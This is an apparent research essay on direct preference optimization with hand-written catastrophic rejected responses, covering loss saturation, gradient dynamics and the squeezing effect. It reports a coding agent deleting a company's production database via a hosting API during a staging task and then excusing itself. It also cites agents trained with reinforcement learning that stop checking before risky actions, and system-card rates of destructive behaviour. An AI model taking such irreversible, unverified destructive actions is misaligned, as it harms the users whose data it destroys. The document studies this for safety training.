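# Direct preference optimization when the rejected response is one the model would almost never produce

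## Training an agent on a disaster it would never cause

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, the model should learn to favour the chosen response and avoid the rejected one. Developers apply DPO to chatbots and to agents, which are language models that act on computers through software tools. To make an agent safer, developers sometimes use a catastrophic action as the rejected response, such as a command that deletes a company's main database. Most agents would almost never issue that command, so it is unclear what a model can learn from such a pair and what else the training changes in the model.

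The fear behind such pairs has some basis. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds. Railway later restored the data from its own disaster backups.

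Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the command. It is a single web request containing an access token that the agent had found on the user's machine, the instruction "volumeDelete" and a volume's identifier. It does not contain the words "production" or "database". When the founder of PocketOS confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the command is at least consistent with this one, because the same request with a different identifier could have been routine cleanup.

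### Tool calls as strings

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes how an agent works in ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks. In one task, a user's disk is almost full. The agent reads the instruction and a description of its tools, then picks a tool and writes an input for it. A second language model makes up a plausible result, which the agent reads before acting again. This loop continues until the agent gives a final answer. In real use, actual software produces the results.

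The agent does everything in this loop by writing text. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, includes a typical case. A user wants the price of Bitcoin, and the call consists of a tool's name and two arguments in JSON, a common text format for data. The currency is "usd" in the chosen call and "USD" in the rejected one. A person would read the two as the same request, but a case-sensitive program would run the first and fail on the second.

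The model writes such a string one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Such products quickly become tiny, so we add natural logarithms instead. The sum is the response's log-probability, measured in nats. A log-probability of −3 is a probability of about 5%, and −30 is about 1 in 10 trillion. Each further token can only lower the total, so long responses have low log-probabilities even when every word in them is natural.

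### The DPO loss and its pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The aim there is a policy (the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that earns a high reward $r$ without straying far from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from before this training. For a given reward, the best policy $\pi^*$ has a known form:

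$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first logarithm is the response's log-ratio: its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley-Terry model of human preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute cheaply, cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

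$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected response, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over them. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin is the difference inside the inner brackets, the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. β multiplies the margin, and Plaut gives 0.1 as its usual default.

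Policy and reference model are identical when training starts, so the margin of every pair is zero and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the rejected response by 10 nats and leaves the chosen one alone. The margin is then 10, β times the margin is 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. It makes no difference to this sum whether the rejected response began at −3 or at −30. The loss registers changes from the reference model, and a response that was already negligible counts for as much at the outset as one the model gives every day. (As the margin grows the pair's influence fades, which is known as saturation.)

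In the original recipe, the reference model produces both responses and people mark which they prefer, so both are responses the model does write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls such pairs on-policy because they come from the policy being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy responses come from a person, another model, or an edit to an existing response. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would want to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they proposed first training the reference model to reproduce the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch but gives the model no training on the rejected ones.

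*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) measured this mismatch on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by comparing the probabilities that models gave to their own responses and to the dataset's. Every starting model in the comparison gave higher probabilities to its own. The dataset's responses were ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so a command that wipes a database should be much less probable still.

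### Why developers write the disaster themselves

On-policy training can only correct what the policy does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes its objective as a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under the policy. If a response has a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, a penalty of a million points lowers the objective by one ten-millionth of a point. In practice the penalty has no effect, because training estimates the sum from samples and the response never appears in them.

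Far more common harms can also have too little influence on training. *TAP* (2026) used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores an agent's own attempts at a task against one another, to train agents on tasks where acting at once is usually harmless and saves steps, but does damage in the roughly 10% of episodes that hold a hidden risk. Harmful episodes carried only between 2% and 10% of the objective's weight. The agents sometimes checked before acting at first, but did so less as training went on. On one benchmark, CAPE-Bench, all three models ended up breaking the safety constraint in almost every risky episode. Training favored acting at once because it earned a higher average reward, and a harm that never occurs in training does not lower that average at all.

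DPO avoids the problem because the rejected response doesn't have to come from the agent. A developer can write out the forbidden command, and training will lower its probability even if the agent has never produced it.

Some evidence also seems to favour pairs with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports no gain from regenerating the responses in an older preference dataset with better models. Its explanation is that the models had all become too good, so the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed enough. Pairs built for greater contrast did significantly better. But that contrast was in quality, between responses that were all real attempts by language models, so the result is little evidence that a response no model would write makes a good rejected response.

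Published methods for creating rejected examples of tool use produce milder errors than dropping a database. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which trains models that read images to reason through safety checks, corrupted good reasoning traces with one of five kinds of error, such as leaving out a necessary check or inventing a tool's output. Prompting produced 3,000 corrupted traces, and a model then generated more, for 18,654 pairs in total. Pötzsch and colleagues obtained their rejected calls from six small models that make mistakes naturally. Still, the rejected responses in both datasets may be text that the model being trained would never produce.

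OpenAI used a different method that stays on-policy. It had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits in the middle of a task. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This makes the dangerous situation common in training, but the method still depends on the model making mistakes by itself. If the agent never drops a database, even when the developer tries to provoke it, there is still nothing to punish.

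### The database server

The example from here on is a user asking an agent to free space on a database server. In the chosen response, the agent lists the backups and asks before deleting anything. The rejected response, which a developer wrote by hand, is a 40-token tool call that drops the production database, deleting it and everything in it. The call's log-probability under the reference model is −30.

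In 5% of runs, the same agent deletes a log folder without checking whether anyone needs the contents. None of the training pairs include this near miss, a careless action that the policy sometimes takes. Deleting the log folder also resembles the PocketOS deletion more than dropping the database does, because the PocketOS agent also took a plausible shortcut without verifying what it would destroy.

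### Rare decisions and foreign wording

A log-probability of −30 applies to only one exact string. It doesn't prove that the agent would never drop the database, because other strings could also drop it.

A log-probability of −30 nats spread evenly over 40 tokens is −0.75 per token, or a probability of 47% each. An agent could write this string without producing a single surprising token. The same total could also come mostly from one token. Suppose the token that commits the agent to dropping the database has a log-probability of −27, and the other 39 together add −3, so that each has a probability of about 93%. The model would then almost never produce the token that commits it to dropping the database, though every other token in the string would be likely.

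A response can lie far outside the policy's distribution because it reflects a rare decision or because it uses foreign wording. A rare decision is an act the agent hardly ever chooses, however it might phrase it. Foreign wording is phrasing the agent would not use, though it may perform the act itself all the time. If another model wrote the command to delete the log folder, with different comments and a different order of arguments, that string could easily score −30 even if the agent deletes the folder in one run out of twenty. A call that a developer types by hand, like the one in the example, probably combines a rare decision with foreign wording.

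The probability of an act is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that carry it out:

$$P(\text{act} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{act}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

This sum can be surprisingly large. If each of the 40 positions allowed two equally likely tokens, either of which would still drop the database, there would be $2^{40}$ wordings, about 1.1 trillion. At −30 nats each, together they would give the act a probability of about 10%. Real tool calls vary much less, since the tool's name and the JSON punctuation are fixed. With ten such free choices instead of forty, the total is about 1 in 10 billion. But an agent can also destroy the data with quite different commands, such as dropping the database, erasing the directory that holds the files, or asking the hosting provider to delete the volume. OpenAI similarly observes that an everyday instruction like "clean the folder" can hide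 several dangerous operations.

A developer can get some idea of why a rejected response is improbable by looking at its log-probabilities token by token. A single steep drop where the call turns destructive suggests a rare decision, while low probabilities throughout suggest wording unlike the model's own. Having the model write the response itself under special instructions can remove most of that unfamiliar wording. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for the chosen side of safety pairs. The developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a system prompt, and adopted the model's own. A prompt that tells the agent to play a reckless administrator might similarly yield destructive calls in the agent's own style. Under the normal prompt, those calls would be improbable mainly because of what they do.

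To find out how often the agent commits the act, though, someone has to run it and count. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no case in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A thousand runs without a dropped database therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. That bound is far above 1 in 10 trillion, and it is not especially reassuring given the rates reported for current agents. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a June 2026 OpenAI system card in which the rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulations was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. At the newer model's rate, a thousand runs would have an 83% chance of showing no destructive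 behaviour. Lowering the bound to 0.003% would take 100,000 clean runs.

The count also has to include every action that had the harmful effect, whatever command caused it. A search of the logs for "drop database" would have missed the PocketOS deletion. The bound covers only the kind of situation that the runs contain. Any number of clean runs with working credentials would have given little evidence of what that agent does when the credentials fail.

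The near miss is much easier to observe. If the agent deletes the log folder in 5% of runs, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 59 runs. Each deletion provides a rejected response that the agent itself produced.

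## How the training signal from such a pair dies out

DPO trains by gradient descent. Each step works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The loss formula determines how much a single pair contributes to that step. If $m$ is the pair's margin, its loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and the slope of that loss is

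$$\frac{d}{dm}\left[-\log \sigma(\beta m)\right] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The reference model never changes, so the margin moves only through the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. The chain rule gives the pair's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

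The bracket sets the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The gradient weight in front of it, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, sets the strength of the update and shrinks as the margin grows. This shrinking is partly a safeguard, as Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the weight.

DPO scales the gradients for both responses in a pair by the same weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. If the margin grows only because the rejected response has become less probable, training on the chosen response still weakens by the same factor. In the database example, the agent would also stop learning to list the backups and ask first.

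### Full strength at the start

Every pair starts with a margin of 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. With β at 0.1, every pair, including the database pair, therefore starts with a gradient weight of 0.05, however improbable its rejected response is.

Training adjusts the network's weights, and the formula above is the gradient with respect to those weights. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, instead differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability and get the gradient weight divided by that probability. For the database command this means dividing by about $10^{-13}$, and they warn of unbounded updates when the probability nears zero. But a given change in the network's weights moves a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount, so the two factors cancel, which leaves the formula above.

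### Forty small falls

A log-probability can't exceed 0, which corresponds to certainty, but it has no lower limit. In one example from *Rethinking DPO*, the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 under the reference model, so training can raise its log-ratio by at most 0.92 nats, while the rejected response's log-ratio can fall by any amount.

Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response stays the same and that of the rejected response falls by 46 nats. At β = 0.1, β times the margin is then 4.6, and the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-4.6)$, or about 0.01. This is a fiftieth of its initial value, and the pair's loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.01.

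A fall of 46 nats doesn't require a dramatic change at any single position, because it is spread over the database command's 40 tokens. The average fall is 1.15 nats per token, which reduces a token's probability to a little under a third of its former value. If the command's initial log-probability of −30 was also spread evenly, each token's probability goes from 47% to 15%.

The fall can also come mostly from one token. A language model gives each candidate token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the score of a very improbable token by 1 lowers its log-probability by almost exactly 1. For a token at 93%, the same change lowers it by only about 0.11. So if the command is improbable because the agent rarely decides to drop the database, the token that commits it to that decision is the one whose log-probability falls most easily.

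Meanwhile, the log-probability of the whole command has fallen from −30 to −76, or from a probability of about $10^{-13}$ to about $10^{-33}$. Users could not tell the difference, because even before training, an agent that handled a million such requests a day would have produced this exact string only about once in 29,000 years. After training, it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

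Suppose, for simplicity, that the near miss, deleting the log folder, has only one possible wording, with a probability of 5%. Lowering its log-probability by 5 nats cuts that to 0.03%, while σ falls only from 0.5 to 0.38. Most of the probability is gone, and further training on the pair can still reduce what remains. Lowering the database command by the same 5 nats takes as much gradient but prevents nothing.

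The speed of saturation depends on the length of the call and on β. The table gives the fall that cuts σ to 0.01 for a call that starts at −30, with the chosen response unchanged:

| β | Tokens in the call | Total fall (nats) | Fall per token (nats) | Probability of the call afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 46 | 1.15 | about $10^{-33}$ |
| 0.1 | 2 | 46 | 23 | about $10^{-33}$ |
| 0.05 | 40 | 92 | 2.3 | about $10^{-53}$ |
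| 0.05 | 2 | 92 | 46 | about $10^{-53}$ |

In a two-token call, each token has to become about 10 billion times less probable to produce the same saturation. If training lowers every token at the same rate, the long call saturates twenty times sooner. Halving β doubles the required fall. It also halves the initial gradient weight, from 0.05 to 0.025, so the pair affects training less at first but for longer. After the first 46 nats, σ is still 0.09 at the lower β, and the gradient weight is about four and a half times what it would be at β = 0.1. If the rejected response was already negligible, the lower β therefore prolongs training against a string whose probability still doesn't matter.

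*PairIT* (2026), which concerns language models that design molecules, puts a bound on the fading:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\| \le 2M\beta\, e^{-\beta m}$$

Here $M$ limits the size of the gradient of either response's log-probability. The bound on the pair's gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin of the whole sequence grows. *PairIT* contrasts this with ordinary token-by-token training, where more differences between two molecules mean more positions to learn from. In DPO, if a larger difference produces a larger margin, the pair's gradient fades sooner. A long, catastrophically bad response is therefore likely to stop contributing to training earlier than a short one.

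### Do improbable responses have a gradient at all?

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for models that answer questions about images. They argue that responses the reference model would almost never produce give no training signal from the outset. They consider a chosen response whose probability under the reference model approaches zero. Because the log-ratio has that probability in its denominator, they conclude that the log-ratio goes to infinity. The margin would then go to infinity too, and the gradient weight would go to zero.

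The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two assign the same probability to every response. The log-ratio of a chosen response therefore starts at 0, whether its log-probability is −30 or −300. The argument overlooks this because it treats the numerator, the policy's probability, as fixed when the denominator, the reference model's probability, is small.

The argument also doesn't carry over to the rejected side. If a rejected response had an infinite log-ratio, the margin would be minus infinity and σ(−βm) would be 1, so the gradient weight would be twice its starting value. Citing *P²-DPO* to show that a catastrophic rejected response has no gradient therefore gets the sign wrong.

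In *P²-DPO*, Zhang and colleagues computed a score for the gap between preference pairs and the base model. It averaged −58.52 on RLHF-V, a dataset of answers corrected by people, and was positive for both kinds of pair that their own method generates. This is evidence that the corrected answers are far from what the model would write. The experiments do not measure gradients, but the benchmark results suggest that training on the corrected answers still has some effect. Ordinary DPO on RLHF-V pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark from 36.4% to 34.5% and raised its average score on POPE, a test of object hallucination, from 85.10 to 86.38. These gains are modest, but they would not have occurred if the gradient had been zero.

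Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the rejected side more directly in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained models to write code with DPO, using verified solutions as the chosen responses and failed attempts as the rejected ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, they sampled a fixed pool of failed attempts from each of several source models, then selected attempts that were either more or less probable under the reference model. For every source, training on the less probable attempts produced the better model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the trained model solved 63.14% of problems when the rejected attempts were less probable and 61.88% when they were more probable.

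Those pairs worked even though their rejected responses had a low reference probability, but low probability alone was not enough. When Cai and colleagues used gibberish of matching length as the rejected response, it added little beyond continued training on the chosen responses. The rejected responses that helped were improbable code that still related to programming tasks. A command that drops a database falls between the two, because it is real tool use but not a failed attempt to free disk space.

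### What survives of the argument

The argument does hold if the reference probability is exactly zero. The best policy multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so it also gives the response zero probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implied reward is undefined in this case and poorly calibrated where the reference probability is merely small. However, softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model's own probabilities do not create this case.

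More important in practice, the gradient weight depends on how far a response's log-probability has moved, not on its current value. If a chosen response starts at a log-probability of −100 and training raises it by 46 nats without changing the rejected response's, the pair is saturated at β = 0.1. The chosen response is then at −54, a probability below $10^{-23}$, so the model will still almost never produce it.

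Some evidence suggests that improbable chosen responses remain unlearned. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) tracked the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised responses. DPO alone barely changed this average, but it rose significantly when a separate alignment step first brought such responses closer to the model's own distribution. This supports the advice in *P²-DPO* to train on responses the model could have written. It does not show that the gradient was zero at the start, since a response can stay improbable for other reasons, such as a learning rate that is too low or training that mostly lowers the rejected response's probability.

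A pair can also saturate before the policy ranks it correctly. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −10. After the margin has grown by 46 nats, σ is down to 0.01, but the policy still favors the rejected response by 4 nats, making it about 55 times as probable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) similarly describes a region where the loss keeps falling while the policy still prefers the rejected response, and where the gradient becomes too weak to move the policy out easily.

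The database pair has the opposite problem. If the chosen response is a normal thing for the agent to write, the reference model already ranks it far above the rejected one, but the DPO loss doesn't count that gap. The pair starts with the same σ of one half as a pair the reference model ranks badly wrong, and its margin has to grow by the same amount before its training signal fades.

Replacing the reference model during training would restart this process. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains in three stages of increasing difficulty and makes the current policy the new reference after each. If a developer did this with the database pair still in the data, the pair's margin would return to 0 and its gradient weight to 0.05. The next stage would then push the command's log-probability below −76.

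### No finite stopping point

The gradient weight gets smaller but never reaches zero, so it is worth asking where training would end if it ran forever. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked this out for a response that always wins. Dividing the formula for the best policy at one response by the same formula at the other gives

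$$\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\; e^{-\left[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right]/\beta}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer the chosen response is σ of the difference in rewards between the chosen and rejected responses. This probability is exactly 1 only if the difference is infinite. Under the optimal policy, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's is proportional to exp(−difference/β), so an infinite difference gives the rejected response zero probability for every positive β. β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but it has no effect on this endpoint.

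This situation is common because most preference datasets contain one judgment per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that even if people would prefer a response only 80% of the time, a handful of judgments can easily all go the same way, and DPO then treats the preference as certain. When the rejected response drops a database, presumably everyone would reject it every time, so there is no such sampling error.

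"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" reports a test of DPO on a toy problem with three possible actions and no language model. Each pair of actions appeared once in the data, and the preferences followed a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on the best action at every regularization strength tested. The paper's alternative loss, IPO, kept the policy closer to the reference because it gives the margin a finite target.

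In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to a whole dataset in which no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. They assumed a policy flexible enough to set each response's probability separately. Such a policy minimizes the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response more than zero. They argue that β can slow the approach to this endpoint but cannot change it.

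How slow is the approach? Assume that the difference between the two gradients in the bracket keeps a constant squared length $K$, and that the steps are small. The margin then grows over training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) as

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta K\,\sigma(-\beta m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta m + e^{\beta m} - 1 = \beta^2 K t$$

At β = 0.1, the margin reaches 10 nats in less than 3% of the time it takes to reach 46 nats. Beyond 46 nats, doubling the training time adds only about 7 more. The margin goes to infinity, but only logarithmically, so a real training run stops far short of that limit. $K$ will not stay constant in a real network, so the formula is only a guide to the general shape.

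Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every pair in the data saturates together, the steps therefore shrink much less than the gradients do, and a pair's gradient weight mainly determines how much it counts relative to the others. In a varied dataset, pairs the model has yet to learn contribute far more to each update than a saturated database pair does. But if every rejected response in the dataset is catastrophic, training could keep lowering their probabilities for much longer than the small gradients suggest.

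### Loss, margin and pair accuracy

Developers commonly monitor a DPO run by its average loss, its average margin and its pair accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). All three soon look excellent on the database pair. The pair counts as correct as soon as an update raises its margin above zero, even by a hundredth of a nat. After the 46-nat fall, the loss is 0.01.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* uses a stricter version of accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. This is a better check for pairs the reference model gets wrong. But the database pair passes it before training begins if the chosen response's log-probability starts above −30.

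The loss can be low even if the chosen response has not become more likely. Cho and colleagues mapped the loss for a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. The loss was lowest where the rejected response's probability was close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. In an analysis by Fisch and colleagues, some policies that minimize the loss give nearly all their probability to responses that are not in the training data.

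The loss for the database pair depends on the probabilities of exactly two strings. It does not include other commands that would destroy the same data, or the deletion of the log folder. If two trained agents match on both probabilities, they have the same loss, margin and pair accuracy on this pair, even if one has stopped deleting the log folder and the other now deletes it in 40% of runs instead of 5%.

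The average loss over a mixed dataset can hide the same failure. Suppose half the pairs have a catastrophic rejected response and have reached a loss of 0.01, while the other half have a near miss as theirs and are still at 0.69. The average loss is 0.35, about half its initial value, although the agent has learned nothing from the pairs about mistakes it actually makes. Plotting the two groups separately would reveal this.

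## How pushing down an unlikely response reshapes all the others

Probabilities add up to one, so training can't lower the probability of one response without raising that of others. The database command started at about $10^{-13}$, so removing it completely would free almost no probability for other responses. But an update against such a response can still move several percentage points of probability between responses that appear nowhere in the pair. When training pushes down an output that was already unlikely, probability concentrates on the output that was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

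### One step on four words

Suppose the agent has opened a call to its database tool and is about to write the first word of a command. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only four candidates, each a single token: SELECT, which reads data (60% probability); SHOW, which displays settings (30%); VACUUM, which reclaims unused disk space (9.99%); and DROP, which deletes things (0.01%).

Softmax computes these probabilities from the tokens' scores, or logits, $z$:

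$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A gradient step of size $s$ that lowers the log-probability of token $l$ changes the logits like this:

$$z_l \to z_l - s\,(1-p_l), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Pushing down a rejected token $l$ lowers its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its own token's probability. Raising the other logits also makes $l$ less likely because it increases the denominator of $l$'s probability. Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that raising the logit of the likeliest token increases this denominator most.

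With $s = 1$, a step against DROP lowers DROP's logit by 0.9999 and raises the logits of SELECT, SHOW and VACUUM by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0999. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those after a step of the same size against SHOW.

| Next word | Before | After a step against DROP | After a step against SHOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 60% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| SHOW | 30% | 25.2% | 11.0% |
| VACUUM | 9.99% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
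| DROP | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.007% |

The step against DROP raised SHOW's logit, but SHOW still lost probability because SELECT's logit rose twice as much. VACUUM lost almost a third of its probability, although it may be the right command for a user who wants to free disk space. SELECT gained 8 percentage points, with less than a hundredth of a point coming from DROP and the rest from SHOW and VACUUM. In the step against SHOW, SELECT gained about 21 points, 19 of them from SHOW.

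Making DROP rarer would not weaken the step. As $p_l$ approaches zero, the fall in DROP's logit approaches the full $s$, and the rises in the other logits stay the same. If DROP had a probability of $10^{-13}$ instead of 0.01%, the other three results would barely change.

On-policy reinforcement learning would multiply the expected push against DROP by 0.0001, the probability of sampling it, but DPO's gradient weight has no such factor. Ren and Sutherland similarly note that PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, avoids large negative gradients where the policy's probability is small.

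In real training, the step size $s$ is much smaller than 1. Ren and Sutherland analyzed a simple classifier in which a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector, represents the input and training adjusts only the output layer. In that classifier, $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. DPO also multiplies this by the gradient weight. But a training run takes many steps, and their effects can add up.

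### Which outputs lose probability

For a small step against token $l$, the log-probability of any other token $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\left(p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples from the distribution are the same token. It is large when one token dominates and small when many tokens are about equally likely. For the four words it is 0.46, so if the rejected token is very rare, another token gains only if its probability is above about 46%. Only SELECT is. When the rejected token is SHOW, the threshold drops to 16%, but VACUUM is still below it.

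Ren and Sutherland prove that, in their classifier, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. That token gains because no other logit rises by more than its own, so the softmax denominator can't grow by as large a factor as the token's numerator.

They also describe several trends that they do not prove in general, including that a more peaked distribution produces more squeezing. The formula is consistent with this. If 50 tokens each have a probability of 2%, the sum of squares is also 2%, and every token except the rejected one gains. If one token has 93% and a single alternative has 7%, a step of size 1 that pushes down a third token of negligible probability cuts the alternative to about 3%. Tool calls contain many peaked positions like this because the format largely determines the next token.

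According to Ren and Sutherland, when the rejected token is rarer, the most likely token gains more probability and the other tokens lose more. The four-word example supports only the claim about the other tokens. VACUUM ends lower when the rejected word is DROP (6.9%) than when it is SHOW (8.2%), but SELECT, the most likely word, also ends lower, at 68% instead of 81%.

This result holds beyond the chosen numbers because $p_l$ has a plus sign in the formula for every other token, including the likeliest. If two steps of equal size start from the same distribution and neither pushes down the likeliest token, the step against the rarer token raises the likeliest token's probability less. But the rarer the rejected token, the larger the share of that gain that comes from tokens outside the pair. The share was about 9% in the step against SHOW and over 99% in the step against DROP.

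Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a 50-class classifier, taking a single step each time. When all classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then made classes 5 to 11 fairly likely, with class 11 the most likely. Pushing down class 11 moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, whose probability was roughly $10^{-5}$, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

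The most likely output isn't necessarily a good one, as Ren and Sutherland also point out. Pushing down an unlikely action can therefore make an agent's behavior better or worse. In a simplified example where each action is a single token, an agent might ask before deleting anything in 95% of runs and delete the log folder in 5%. A step of size 1 against a third action with negligible probability, dropping the database, would cut log folder deletions to about 2%, even though the preference pair never mentions the log folder.

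Now suppose that when the agent's credentials don't work, it takes a risky shortcut in 60% of runs and asks for help in the other 40%. If the same push also affects this situation, the agent takes the shortcut in about 65% of runs. The squeezing effect makes the agent's most common behavior more frequent, so it helps only where that behavior is already safe.

### When the chosen response cancels the squeeze

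So far the calculation has left out the chosen response, and DPO never pushes a rejected response down without also pulling a chosen one up. Suppose both responses are single tokens, $c$ and $l$, that follow the same context. The pull on $c$ raises its own logit by $s(1-p_c)$ and lowers every other logit by $s$ times that token's probability. Adding the push against $l$ gives

$$z_c \to z_c + s, \qquad z_l \to z_l - s$$

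and no other logit changes. The terms that caused the squeezing cancel, however rare the rejected token is.

If VACUUM is the chosen token and DROP the rejected one, a step of size 1 raises VACUUM from 10% to 23%. SELECT falls from 60% to 51% but is still the most likely token. When training can change each logit separately, as this example assumes, the chosen token always gains probability. Real models compute their logits from shared parameters, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the chosen token can then lose probability even when both responses are single tokens.

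Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar. In longer responses, the contexts soon become dissimilar. Until the responses diverge, they have the same tokens in the same contexts, so the pull and the push cancel completely. At the first token that differs, the context is still the same, and only the squeezing terms cancel. After that, each response has its own context, and the rejected response's tokens receive a push with no pull to offset it.

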